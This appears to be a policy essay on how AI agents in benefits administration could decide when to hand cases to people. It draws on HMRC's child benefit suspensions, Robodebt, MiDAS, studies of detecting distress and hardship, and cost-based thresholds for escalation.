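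HMRC ran a pilot from March to December 2024 on a random sample of 200,000 claimants. The Home Office returned the names of those who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. HMRC investigated 4,183 of these matches. Experienced staff first checked the payroll tax system, PAYE, for signs that each claimant still had a job in the UK. This check cleared 527 people, whose payments continued. HMRC opened enquiries into the other 3,656, suspended their payments at once and asked for proof that they lived in the UK. It found 2,245 of them, or 61%, ineligible.

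HMRC regarded this as a strong result because its other child benefit enquiries found fraud or error in about half of cases. It also took the 61% as support for suspending payments immediately. But the other 1,411 people were eligible, so even in the pilot, which had experienced staff and a payroll check, nearly two in five suspensions wrongly stopped someone's payments.

For the full rollout, HMRC moved the payroll check from the start of the process to the end. It had planned to use staff who had worked on tax credits, but they weren't available in time. It judged the check too complicated for the temporary staff used instead, because it involves tasks such as interpreting gaps in pay and telling a wage from a workplace pension. Officials made the change at a working-level meeting without formally assessing the risk. The period covered by the travel data had also grown from 12 months to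 five years, which HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. Checks after a change to a pilot might have caught both problems.

Between August and October 2025, HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended payment at the start of each. The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* describes a Belfast mother who flew to Italy and came home through Dublin. HMRC stopped her payments and told her, accurately, that "we have no record of your return". The same article describes a Tesco employee from Staines who had taken his family to Vienna for five days in 2023, flying both ways through Heathrow. A payroll check would probably have cleared him. A Liverpool music teacher lost her payments after a day trip to Amsterdam. She told the Guardian, whose investigation Toth reports, that HMRC wanted proof she hadn't been living there since February, even though her universal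 credit records at another department showed she was in the UK.

According to HMRC, staff suspended each payment manually, so the suspensions also met the rule that only a person may take someone's money away. That did little for these families, because the process required staff to suspend payments before anyone had looked at payroll or heard from the claimant.

### How many were eligible?

By April 2026, HMRC had found 9,010 of the 23,794 claimants (38%) ineligible and 14,156 (59%) eligible. It had cleared 5,327 of the eligible claimants through a simplified payroll check, which it brought back in late October, and confirmed the other 8,829 in other ways. The remaining 628 cases were still undecided, mostly because claimants had asked HMRC to reconsider a decision against them.

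Newspapers and official bodies have published quite different numbers:

- The number of suspensions appeared in October 2025 as 23,489. Toth's article had first put it at almost 35,000 and then corrected it. The auditors' later count is 23,794.
- In its press release, the National Audit Office wrote that "over 8000" eligible claimants had lost payments without warning. This appears to count the 8,829 and leave out the 5,327 whom HMRC cleared through payroll.
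- In January 2026, HMRC reported many more reinstatements, as the headline of Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* shows. The Public Accounts Committee's *HMRC’s anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* (2026) repeats the corresponding share, over 70%.

HMRC withdrew the January figures in March. It had wrongly included cases that it had screened but never opened, according to Beyond The Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), a summary of HMRC's letter to Parliament. HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), gave the newest count in a September letter. On 27 July, about 14,400 claimants were eligible and 9,300, or 39%, were ineligible, with around 100 cases open. He also revised the number of eligible people in January to 13,100.

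Even the final numbers are uncertain. From late October, HMRC let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents. The National Audit Office thinks this probably lowered the standard of proof, so some of the 14,400 may not have qualified. Conversely, HMRC ended the awards of people who never replied, some of whom may have been living in the UK all along. Its count of ineligible claimants fell from 9,600 in March to 9,300 in July as people challenged decisions and sent more evidence.

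According to the audit figures, the missing payroll check accounts for only some of the wrongly suspended payments. If HMRC had cleared the 5,327 people at the start, it would still have suspended 18,467 payments, and 8,829 of those claimants (48%) later proved eligible. Payroll records don't cover the self-employed or people living on benefits. Asking claimants before stopping their payments would have protected far more of them than checking one more database.

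### What the suspensions cost, and what HMRC changed

HMRC handled over 22,500 calls about the rollout between August 2025 and February 2026, nearly one for every enquiry. Calls rose from 141 in the week beginning 8 September to 3,205 in the week beginning 27 October. HMRC couldn't tell the auditors how long people had waited on average to get their payments back.

HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million, compared with the £128 million it had assumed for 2025–26. It had assumed it would find 20,475 ineligible claims, but the £60 million estimate is based on about 9,500. Both work out at a little over £6,000 a claim, so the shortfall came from finding fewer ineligible claims. Skipping the payroll check didn't directly cause this, since the check mainly removes eligible people. But HMRC stopped opening enquiries at the end of October so that staff could deal with existing cases,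 and it had far fewer enquiries that year than planned. The suspensions therefore seem to have cost the government money as well as hurting families.

When HMRC started again in March 2026, it put the payroll check back at the beginning and gave claimants at least a month to reply before any suspension. It added ferry and Channel Tunnel data and excluded Northern Ireland claimants who had travelled to Ireland. Marks reports that 744 of the 826 Northern Ireland claimants in the first rollout had been eligible. HMRC also began removing cases in which the child was born after the parent's supposed absence, which ordinary code can identify by comparing two dates.

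By 27 July, HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650, finding almost half of the claimants in the closed cases ineligible. It's too early to compare that share with the 39% from the first rollout. In that rollout, eligible people's cases closed sooner, so the ineligible share of closed cases rose from 8% in November 2025 to 41% by February.

The materiality test alone would be of little help to an agent doing this work, because living abroad ends most awards and so all 23,794 matches were material. The agent would have to save staff time through what it did before escalating. While payments continued, it could check payroll and universal credit records, compare the children's dates of birth with the travel dates, and ask the claimant whether she had come home. It might even manage the payroll check that HMRC thought too hard for temporary staff, though the audit did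 not test that. An official would then need to see only the cases that were still unclear and those in which the answer pointed to ending the award.

Britain has since written a rule about acting on a single source, but it doesn't explicitly cover suspending payments. *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive*, an October 2026 press release from the Department for Work and Pensions, describes a new power to make banks flag accounts that suggest undeclared savings or long stays abroad. It says that officials can't make any decision about entitlement on a flag alone. HMRC had very similar advice about the travel data and could argue that it complied, because it suspended payments first and decided entitlement later. A trigger for stopping an agent should therefore cover suspensions explicitly.

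### Robodebt and MiDAS

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, the government created false conflicts between people's reported income and their tax data. Income support there depends on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office's data often gave only a total for the year. When recipients didn't explain a discrepancy or couldn't produce old payslips, the system divided the total evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what they had reported.

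Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. Her annual income is A$13,000, which averages A$500 a fortnight. She truthfully reports no income for the 13 fortnights on benefits, but the average makes it look as if she hid A$500 in each of them. Her reports and the tax record are both correct. The tax record doesn't show when she earned the money, so a person should ask her or her employer before anyone mentions a debt.

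The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concluded in 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal. When the Federal Court of Australia approved a settlement in 2021, it said that about A$751 million had been wrongly recovered from about 381,000 people.

Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let a system called MiDAS make findings of fraud without any staff involvement. MiDAS looked for discrepancies between claimants' statements and other records, such as employers' wage reports. The claimants in *Cahoo v SAS Analytics*, a federal appeal decided in 2019, alleged that the system sent people a questionnaire and automatically found fraud if they didn't answer within ten days. The penalty could be four times the overpayment. The agency later reviewed 22,427 of the findings that MiDAS had made alone and concluded that about 93% involved no fraud.

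MiDAS cases needed a person to decide which income figure was right and whether a claimant who had given a wrong figure had meant to deceive anyone. Wage records can't settle the question of intent, because figures can also be wrong when people misread forms or employers report pay in the wrong week. An agency should require the agent to hand over every case that involves a finding of dishonesty, even when both records agree on the money.

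Both systems followed rules that people had written, so neither shows how an AI agent would behave. But an agent could easily repeat the arithmetic without being told to, because dividing by 26 is the obvious way to turn an annual figure into a fortnightly one. Code can guard against this by storing the period with every amount and rejecting any calculation that turns a yearly total into fortnightly earnings without evidence of when the person worked.

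### Where the test fails

The materiality test only runs when two values differ, so it can't catch an error that both sources share. Suppose an employer reports a cleaner's pay as £1,150 when she earned £900. The tax authority stores £1,150, and the benefits agency copies it. If the agency then pre-fills her renewal form with £1,150 and she signs without checking, three sources agree on the wrong figure. The agency can reduce this risk by recording where each value first came from and counting copies as one source. It can also leave the income box empty so that claimants have to enter their own figure.

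Both versions may also be wrong. With a limit of £1,500, the test lets £900 and £1,150 through, but the cleaner may also have a cash job that takes her total to £1,600, which comparing the two known figures won't reveal. A large unexplained gap is some reason to suspect that both figures are wrong, so an agency might send any case to a person when the sources differ by more than, say, half, even if the award would be the same on both.

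Conflicts that would not change the decision on their own can also change it in combination. Suppose the limit applies to household income, and a couple report £900 in wages and £300 from a pension. Payroll shows £1,150 for the wages, and the pension provider shows £400. Correcting only the wages gives a total of £1,450, and correcting only the pension gives £1,300, both under the £1,500 limit. Correcting both gives £1,550, and the couple no longer qualify. The software therefore has to test every combination of corrections. Two conflicts produce four combinations and ten produce 1,024, which is still very little work for a computer.

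For a benefit that falls steadily as income rises, the strict test would send almost every discrepancy to a person, since even a £1 difference changes the award by pennies. An agency will probably want a tolerance, where the law allows one. It should then settle any difference it ignores in the claimant's favour and keep a running total, because one file may contain several. Under the sliding scale in the table, a single £8 gap in monthly income changes the award by £1.60 a month, or £19.20 a year. The agency should also count the gaps by source. If payroll shows £8 more than the claimant's figure in 3,000 renewals, the cause is probably one faulty feed.

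## How can distress and hardship be made into triggers?

Two claimants contact the invented agency. One writes that she can't go on, although the agent is about to renew her award in full. The other politely asks when his renewal will be finished, without mentioning that he has £40 left or that his landlord is taking him to court on Friday. To catch both cases, a system would have to check claimants' records as well as read their messages.

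Distress means signs that a person is in danger, despair or crisis. Frustration with the service, such as "I've sent this form three times", isn't a sign of distress by itself. Hardship means serious material harm that a decision or delay would cause, such as the loss of housing, food or medicine. An agency can detect distress by interpreting what people say, but to detect hardship it has to work out what will happen to them, however calm they sound.

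### Who should take the case?

| What the system finds | Who takes the case | What that person must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| A claimant may be in danger now | Trained staff on duty, within minutes | Speak to her and send emergency services |
| A claimant describes despair or abuse, without immediate danger | A specialist team, the same day | Talk to her, arrange support and make further contact safe |
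| A decision or delay would leave a claimant without essentials | A caseworker, before the money runs out | Pay, postpone or change the decision |

Some people need two of these. If a claimant is in despair because her payment has stopped, a crisis worker may keep her safe tonight, but somebody also has to restart the payment.

An emergency route also has to cover people who don't answer. In 2023, Asia Business Daily described the procedure for check-in calls to people living alone in Yangcheon, a district of Seoul. If someone doesn't answer, the service calls twice more at ten-minute intervals. Staff then go to the home, and if they find no sign of life, they can arrange for the emergency services to break in.

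Claimants of universal credit, Britain's main means-tested benefit, write to staff at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) through an online journal. DWP guidance tells staff to mark a worrying message as a risk if the software hasn't flagged it, and to follow a "Six Point Plan" for threats of suicide or self-harm. It also warns that both partners in a joint claim can read the journal, so staff must not put details of domestic abuse support there. An agent that replied to a disclosure of abuse with a helpline number could put the claimant in danger. In joint claims, code should stop the agent from replying about abuse and pass the message to a specialist team.

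The agency shouldn't rely on the agent to start the transfer either. *DistressBench* (2026), a test from Scale AI, scored 25 models on 718 conversations against criteria written by clinicians. The best model met 88.4% of the weighted criteria and the median model 71.4%, compared with 98.7% for the clinicians' own replies. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it left out at least one step the clinicians had specified for getting the person help. Most of those conversations mentioned some route to human help, but 5.5% did not. An agency can avoid this failure by having separate software transfer the case as soon as a detector fires.

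### How software looks for distress

The simplest detector is a list of phrases. It costs little and is easy to inspect, but it can flag "this form is killing me" and miss a claimant who writes "you won't need to worry about me after Friday". A classifier learns from labelled examples which words tend to appear in urgent messages. A language model can assess the whole conversation, including what the claimant wrote 20 messages earlier.

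DWP already checks about 2 million journal messages a month with a detector that combines phrase matching and a classifier. According to DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages*, an official description published in October 2025, the software searches each message for particular words and phrases, and uses the weight of each, learned from past messages, to estimate the probability that the message is urgent. If the probability is above a set threshold, the message appears in red on a case manager's screen. Previously, staff added flags by hand, which took over 24 hours.

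In 2024, the tool flagged 79.7% of urgent messages (its recall), and 15.3% of its flags were correct (its precision). For every 1,000 urgent messages, it therefore missed 203 and flagged about 4,400 messages that weren't urgent.

The real recall may well be lower. The classifier learned from flags added by specialist staff, who had only flagged messages containing certain key words. An urgent message without those words could therefore enter the data as "not urgent". If the tool failed to flag a similar message, the test would count that as correct. Before training, DWP also removed emojis and very rare phrases, some of which might have been signs of distress.

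These misses do less harm at DWP than they would in a service run by an agent. Case managers still read the messages that the tool doesn't flag, so a missed message gets a slower reply. If an agent answers the messages, a person may never read the urgent ones that aren't flagged. At the same 79.7% recall, that would be about one urgent message in five.

DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner* describes a system that scans about 25,000 letters and other documents a day. It turns handwriting into text, removes personal details and uses a language model called BART to compare the text with eight themes, such as suicide and financial hardship. BART estimates whether a sentence such as "this letter is about financial hardship" follows from the text, and it wasn't trained on examples of each theme. Staff get a daily list of possible cases, open the original letters and decide whether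 to step in.

DWP reports that the scanner made no mistakes on its test set, but publishes no recall or precision figures from live use. The test used at least 15 synthetic documents per theme, some public examples and two real letters. Even if the synthetic letters were realistic, a scanner that misses 18% of letters on a theme would have about a one-in-twenty chance of catching all 15. After launch, staff checked the scanner's output every day and adjusted the thresholds. These checks can find false alarms, but finding misses requires reading some of the letters that the scanner did not flag.

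The best real-world evidence on judging whole conversations comes from Ash, a commercial mental-health chatbot. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) sampled 20,000 conversations that a classifier had screened for suicide and self-harm. They then ran a language model on each conversation four times, and clinicians reviewed those that only the language model had flagged. The clinicians confirmed 80 cases that the classifier had missed, and the chatbot had offered crisis resources in 77 of them.

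Clinicians also read 600 random conversations to look for cases that both had missed. They found six that involved suicide or self-harm. The language model had flagged all six, plus five others, so its precision was 55%. That is much better than DWP's 15%, but with only six cases, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from 54% to 100%. Four of the six named authors work for the company that makes Ash. People also go to Ash to talk about their mental health, so they may describe it more openly than someone reporting a change of address.

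A yes-or-no flag is not enough to choose between the emergency and specialist routes. *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026) tested software on 516 posts from an online forum about suicide, which a psychiatrist had sorted into four levels of severity. It measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. OpenAI's moderation tool scored 0.86 at separating the two higher levels from the two lower ones, but only 0.40 on average across the four levels, because it put too many posts in the most severe one. A language model whose instructions defined each level in clinical terms scored 0.56. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review of earlier studies, found that chatbots did adequately when risk was very high or very low but failed at the levels in between. It is therefore safer to let software decide how soon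 a person reads the message, and to let that person choose between emergency services and a call the next day.

Suicide is one of several dangers to look for. *CRADLE Bench* (Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues, 2025) covers seven kinds of crisis, including domestic violence and child abuse, and labels when each took place. Timing matters a lot in benefits work because claimants often have to describe past events. A woman who mentions a violent former partner to explain a gap in her records may be safe now, or he may have found her new address.

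### Why most alerts are false

Suppose the agency receives 100,000 contacts and 500 of them come from people in danger. Its detector has a recall of 90% and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It then produces:

- 450 true alerts, which are 90% of the 500
- 4,975 false alerts, which are 5% of the other 99,500
- 50 missed people.

Only 450 of the 5,425 alerts, or about 8%, are right. The detector isn't particularly bad, but there are 199 people out of danger for every one in danger, so even a small error rate among people who are not in danger produces many more false alerts than true ones.

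A detector can therefore have excellent test results and still produce mostly false alerts. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) reports a filter that caught 96.7% of messages involving suicide risk and wrongly flagged 2.2% of the others. On its test set, where about one message in seven involved suicide risk, 87.5% of the alerts were right. With the same error rates among the agency's 100,000 contacts, where suicide risk is much rarer, only about 18% of alerts would be right.

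Whether 8% is acceptable depends on what an alert triggers. If a trained person spends three minutes reading the message behind each alert, the 5,425 alerts take 271 hours, or about 36 minutes for each person found to be in danger. Many agencies would think that worthwhile. Sending the police to 4,975 people who are not in danger would be harmful and expensive. The agency can therefore set a low threshold for having someone read a message, but should require that person's judgement before calling emergency services. In the meantime, the agent can show a crisis number, which does little harm if the alert is false, except where somebody else may read the reply.

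### What a second check gains and loses

The agency could add a second check that reads each alert and cancels it if it looks false. Suppose this check cancels 90% of the false alerts but also 10% of the true ones. Staff would get about 900 alerts instead of 5,425, and 45% of them would be true. But the system would miss 95 people instead of 50.

The agency could instead have the second check read all 100,000 contacts and let either check raise an alert. If the second check has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently, the two together miss only five people, but the false alerts nearly double.

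| Arrangement | People found | People missed | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 450 | 50 | 4,975 | 8% |
| Second check can cancel alerts | 405 | 95 | 498 | 45% |
| Either check can raise an alert | 495 | 5 | 9,701 | 5% |

The figure of five missed people is optimistic, because two models may well both misunderstand the same indirect message. Stamatis and colleagues describe an Ash user who set up a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and its urgency. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier had nothing to detect. A model that reads only the latest message would miss it too, so the second check should include the earlier conversation.

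It's better to use the second check to order the alerts than to cancel them. Staff would read the roughly 900 strongest alerts immediately and the other 4,500 later the same day. Of those 4,500 alerts, 45 (1%) involve people in danger. That is twice the rate among all contacts, so the agency shouldn't treat the later group as cleared.

A person can also do the second check. Gwanak, another district of Seoul, began a "Double Check" pilot in June 2026, according to Herald Business. Welfare team leaders in four neighbourhoods review the results of first consultations to catch small warning signs that colleagues missed. This can find more people in need, but it takes time from experienced staff.

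### A bank's agent for distressed customers

Fraud victims are often upset when they contact their bank, and some need more than a refund. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at the British bank NatWest that interviews customers about suspicious payments and classifies each case as fraud, scam, dispute or inconclusive. A separate model looks for signs that the customer is vulnerable or wants to end the chat, and can direct them to a specialist phone line.

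The study's headline result, a 30.6% improvement in accuracy, is for sorting cases, not detecting distress. The improvement is over the bank's old automated phone menu, in tests on about 3,000 synthetic cases. Language models played the customers, using transcripts of real calls. When NatWest's experts tried the agent, they found a 16% improvement.

The researchers report precision and recall above 90% for hand-offs, but they measured both using a set of trigger phrases. A phrase written to signal vulnerability is probably easier to detect than a new widow's remark that her husband always did the banking. The researchers also had a language model grade conversations with yes-or-no answers. It agreed with human experts 79–92% of the time on matters such as factual accuracy, but only about 60% of the time on empathy and frustration. The researchers suggest that people may need to check emotionally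 difficult cases.

The design would suit a public agency, because a separate detector can work even while the main agent is asking about payments. The 90% figure is much less useful there, since a benefits agency hears about evictions, bereavements and hunger as well as fraud, and its own decision may have caused the crisis. NatWest's system also blocks messages that aren't in English, which a public service generally can't do.

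### Other languages and dialects

For *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios*, Ticona and Anastasopoulos (2026) had 100 emergency scenarios translated into 29 languages. People judged a scenario about equally urgent in every language. Language models sometimes rated the same scenario anywhere from "not urgent" to "critical", depending on the language. The scenarios were general emergencies such as disasters, not messages to a benefits office, but an urgency threshold tuned in English could fail for people who write in other languages.

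A model can fail in this way even with high recall. In *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026), some models reached 100% recall by marking every call as at risk, so they were right only about the 52% of calls that were at risk. Translating the calls into English preserved performance, so translation may be a practical option for an agency with few labelled examples in Arabic. The study recommends further validation before use.

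Models can also err more often in one direction. Xu and Hu (2026), in *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B matching posts in English and Chinese. The models underestimated the severity of depression more often in Chinese. Both models are now old, and the study didn't test crisis detection, so it is mainly a reason to measure each language separately.

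Dialect may matter too, but the evidence is less direct because it comes from general knowledge and reading questions. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) took questions that models had answered correctly in standard American English and rewrote them in other dialects. In African American and Singaporean English, accuracy fell by 5–16 percentage points on one test and 7–20 on another. DWP lists non-standard spelling as a risk for its journal tool and relies on staff replying to every message to limit the harm.

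An agency should measure recall and false alarms in each language it serves, using messages from real claimants where it can. Until it has done so for a language, a person who speaks that language should read the messages. The expense should be limited, because the languages with too few messages for a proper test also have the fewest to read.

### Finding hardship in records

Official records contain many signs of hardship. Services Australia's staff guide, *Identifying customer vulnerability and risk issues*, lists debts, requests to waive them, and past crisis payments. It also counts more than three changes of address in a year as a sign of homelessness risk. Other useful signals are rent arrears, no income apart from the benefit, and the recent death of a partner, which can halve a household's income within a week.

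South Korea searches for such signs on a large scale. Asia Business Daily's *Gwanak-gu Introduces Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Identify Welfare Blind Spots* reports that districts use data including power and water cut-offs to find households in crisis. The health ministry now gives local governments 47 types of data, according to SBS Star's *Number of People Identified and Supported in Welfare Blind Spots Increases 44-Fold*. The share of identified people who got support rose from 16.0% to 63.9% over ten years. About 298,000 people received public services, while 579,000 received private-sector support, so many of those identified may have been struggling without qualifying for a public benefit.

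The 63.9% is closer to precision than to recall, because it leaves out people in crisis whom the data never identified. It measures precision only roughly, since some people who got no support may have needed it but refused.

Automated calls are the next step in several districts. Asia Business Daily's *Smart Welfare Counseling... Yeongdeungpo-gu Uses Artificial Intelligence to Identify At-Risk Households* describes one district's plan. The system sends a text message, then calls with a caller ID that shows the neighbourhood and the welfare service. It asks scripted questions about topics such as health, so staff can spend their time on longer conversations.

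BizHankook's *AI Welfare and Care Innovation Task Force Launches* reports that fewer people answer AI calls than ordinary ones, and that talking to a machine about health or money can feel burdensome. So if someone doesn't answer, the agent shouldn't conclude that they aren't in hardship. A person should try to contact them next, particularly if their records show a serious problem such as a water cut-off.

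### The consequence test

Records show that someone is poor or has been in trouble. They don't show whether the agency's next step would make matters worse. For that, the agency can ask:

*Would this decision, or the wait for it, leave the person without food, housing, heating, medicine or another essential before someone could put it right?*

A fixed trigger already sends every refusal and suspension to a person, so the consequence test is mainly useful for detecting harm from delay when nobody has made a decision, and for identifying urgent cases. If 600 adverse cases reach reviewers in a month, the 40 claimants who would run out of food this week should come first.

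Code can roughly estimate how long a claimant's money will last by dividing it by the daily cost of essentials. The man with £40 has no other income, and his award runs out tonight. If food and electricity cost him £10 a day, his money will last four days. If the review queue takes ten days, the trigger fires. A claimant with £3,000 in savings could wait ten days without going hungry, so her case can stay in the normal queue. Where the agency doesn't know someone's savings, the software should assume for this purpose that they have none, because a needless referral wastes only a few minutes.

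The estimate doesn't include the court date on Friday, because no record that the agency holds mentions it. The agent therefore has to ask a direct question, such as:

"If this payment were two weeks late, would you have trouble paying for food, rent, heating or medicine?"

If the man says yes, the agent asks when the trouble would start and passes the date on with the case. It shouldn't demand proof first or judge whether he is exaggerating. As with the box on the German tax return, the software only has to detect the answer. Some people will say yes to get a faster decision, and if many do, the agency can ask reviewers to check a sample. But the agency will probably find out first that its queue is too long.

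The test will fire often for a means-tested benefit because most claimants do have little money to fall back on. When a computer system unlawfully cancelled Australian job seekers' payments, the ombudsman described the possible consequences as "potentially significant, if not catastrophic" (quoted in Brotherhood of St. Laurence, *Urgent employment services reform needed to address compliance failings*, 2025). An agency that can't review all such cases in time can reduce their number by continuing to pay the old award while a renewal is pending.

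### When the rules leave no room for hardship

A hardship trigger is useless if the person who gets the case can't do anything about the hardship. The Dutch childcare benefits affair shows how this can happen. The tax authority paid parents an allowance towards childcare and required them to pay the rest. If parents couldn't prove they had paid their whole share, the authority often reclaimed the entire allowance for the year.

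Suppose a mother's childcare costs €12,000 a year. The allowance covers €10,000 and her share is €2,000, but she can prove only that she paid €1,700. A proportionate rule would reduce her allowance to match the costs actually paid, so she would owe €250, whereas under the authority's reading of the law she owed the full €10,000.

The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, accepted that reading for years. In October 2019 it ruled instead that the authority could grant a proportionate allowance and weigh the consequences of recovering money. In 2020 Parliament added a hardship clause, which lets officials depart from a rule when applying it would be seriously unfair. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in 2021, as Bill Shorten, then an Australian minister, recalled in a parliamentary answer published as the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal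 Commission*.

No AI agent made these decisions, but even one that detected hardship perfectly wouldn't have helped the mother before 2019. It would have sent her case to an official who believed the law required her to repay €10,000, and the official would have confirmed the debt.

When lawyers write a hardship trigger, they should therefore name the power that the reviewer can use, such as waiving a debt, spreading repayments or making an emergency payment. If they can't find one, the case needs to go to someone who can challenge the agency's reading of the law or ask for the law to be changed. The agency should count these cases. If officials want to help fifty families a month but can't, that is good evidence that the rule is wrong. The Dutch courts, ruling on one appeal at a time, took years to reach that conclusion.

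### A flag that somebody has to set

Australia's welfare records can include a vulnerability indicator, which alerts staff that a person may have trouble dealing with the agency. In 2017, the minister Alan Tudge defended the Robodebt scheme by saying that people with this indicator didn't get its notices. A freedom-of-information request on the website Right to Know quotes him and asks what counts as vulnerable and how many people have the indicator.

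The protection applied only if someone had set it. If a homeless man had never told the agency he was homeless, or had told a clerk who didn't record it, the software couldn't distinguish him from a man with a secure home. According to Shorten, a political opponent of the government that ran the scheme, homeless people and people fleeing domestic violence were among those who got no extra support when it began.

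The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended that the agency record anything likely to affect a person's ability to deal with a compliance check, whichever payment they receive. It also recommended that these indicators never expire automatically, and that staff contact the person before removing one. If the agency means to exclude a group from a compliance process, it should write the exclusion into the technical specification. The Australian Government accepted all of the commission's recommendations, at least in principle.

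If a record has such a flag, the agent should hand over any action that could harm the person, but it can conclude almost nothing from a missing flag. Software can make this clearer by storing one of three values, "yes", "asked, and the person said no" or "nobody has asked". If nobody has asked, the agent should ask before it sends anything about a debt or a missed deadline. Services Australia similarly advises its staff to discuss a person's circumstances as well as check the records.

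### Profiling, sensitive data and hidden need

Searching records for signs of hardship is a form of profiling, and agencies have used profiling against claimants. The Dutch tax authority used nationality in a model that selected childcare claims for checks. In Britain, DWP uses its Advances model to find suspect claims for advance payments. DWP's own analyses of the model found disparities by age, reported illness, nationality and couple status, according to the barristers' magazine Counsel. A claimant might reasonably fear that arrears and frequent moves will mark her as a fraud risk.

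The agency can reduce this danger by using hardship signals only to bring a case forward and send it to someone who can help. Code can block fraud staff and fraud models from using these signals. Some unfairness will remain, because if a model misses hardship more often in one group, that group gets help more slowly. The agency should compare missed cases across groups and ask everyone facing the same delay the same direct question about hardship, so that help doesn't depend entirely on the model.

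A distress alert is itself sensitive, because "This claimant may be suicidal" is information about health even if the model is wrong. In Britain, the stricter rules on health data would apply if an agent used the alert in an entitlement decision. DWP's letter scanner limits exposure by removing personal details before the analysis and giving staff a document number instead of a name. An agency could also delete an alert once someone has checked it and found it to be false.

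Deleting alerts can be reconciled with the Royal Commission's advice that indicators shouldn't expire. A record that a claimant needs letters in large print, or can't manage a deadline alone, should stay until she says otherwise. An alert about one message in March serves a short-term purpose, so it can be deleted afterward. If a specialist learns from the alert that the claimant needs lasting support, they can ask her what to record.

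The hardest objection is that many people hide their need. A parent may fear that admitting to an empty fridge will prompt a visit from social services. Better models won't solve this, because software can't find suicidal thoughts in text if the person never types anything about them, as *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* makes plain.

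The consequence test helps with hidden hardship because it doesn't depend on the claimant disclosing it. The £40 is on the man's form, and the agency knows when his award ends. An agency can also let people ask to speak to a person without giving a reason. Hidden distress is much harder to detect, since a woman who has decided to tell nobody may complete her renewal in five cheerful messages. An agency shouldn't claim that its detector finds everyone in danger, or treat a calm conversation as evidence that a claimant is safe.

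## How can an agent tell that it may be wrong or that a case is new?

Some renewals will set off none of the triggers described so far and still be decided wrongly. Suppose a claimant uploads a blurred photo of a payslip, and the agent reads £1,130 as £1,180. The tax record for that month hasn't arrived, so nothing contradicts the figure, and the claimant has no reason to complain yet. To catch such a case, the agency needs an estimate of how likely the agent is to be wrong and a rule for how much risk to accept before a person reviews the case.

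### When is a review worth its cost?

Suppose that a review costs c_l, a wrong action costs c_w and a correct action costs nothing. If the agent has a probability p of being right, it is wrong in a share 1 − p of such cases, so acting costs (1 − p) × c_w on average. Escalating costs c_l every time. The agency should therefore escalate when

c_l < (1 − p) × c_w

Dividing both sides by c_w and rearranging gives

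p < 1 − c_l / c_w

If a review costs £15 and a wrong decision costs £300, the agent should hand over a case when it is less than 95% likely to be right (1 − 15/300). At 90%, acting costs £30 on average, twice as much as a review. At 98%, it costs £6, so the agency should let the agent act.

This version assumes that reviewers never make mistakes. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) includes the reviewer's accuracy, q. The threshold then becomes q − c_l / c_w for an agent that has finished its work and only has to decide whether to act. If officials are right 97% of the time, the threshold drops from 95% to 92%, because a review removes less of the risk.

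Most escalations under this rule will be needless, which is acceptable because a review costs £15 and a mistake costs £300, so reviews pay for themselves if one in 20 catches a mistake. In *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026), eleven models checked their own answers to general-knowledge questions and declined to answer when their confidence was below 90%. Only 31.3% of the declined questions were ones they otherwise got wrong. Even at that rate, 100 referrals would cost £1,500 and prevent about £9,400 worth of mistakes.

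### Harm that has no price

The £300 is the weak point of the calculation. An agency can add up the staff time, letters and phone calls needed to correct a mistake, but there is no agreed price for an eviction. If it chooses £3,000, the threshold rises to 99.5%, and if it chooses £30,000, the threshold is 99.95%. Accuracy that high is very hard to measure. To be 95% confident that an agent is right 99.95% of the time, the agency would have to check about 6,000 comparable cases and find no mistakes.

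The agency also pays for the review, while the claimant bears much of the harm from a wrong decision, so an agency that counts only its own costs will set the threshold too low. Costs from other fields are no guide either. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, sets the cost of a review at about 64% of the cost of a missed error. Under the cost rule, software using those figures should act whenever it is more than 36% likely to be right. That threshold may be reasonable for moderating comments on a website, but it is too low for decisions about someone's rent.

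The fixed triggers for refusals, suspensions and discretionary decisions should therefore run before any confidence check. What remains is mostly full renewals and routine steps such as reading a payslip, where the agency can usually estimate how much money a mistake would cost. That estimate should still include the trouble an overpayment causes the claimant when the agency asks for the money back. The 92% threshold in AWS's sample policy makes sense if a wrong approval costs 12.5 times as much as a review, and an agency that copies the figure should check whether that is true of its own cases.

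### Do models follow the rule?

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested whether language models escalate when the costs justify it. The researchers used records of real decisions and outcomes, so they knew the right answers. The models had to predict whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. A fifth task, about whom a self-driving car should save in a crash, was a side check.

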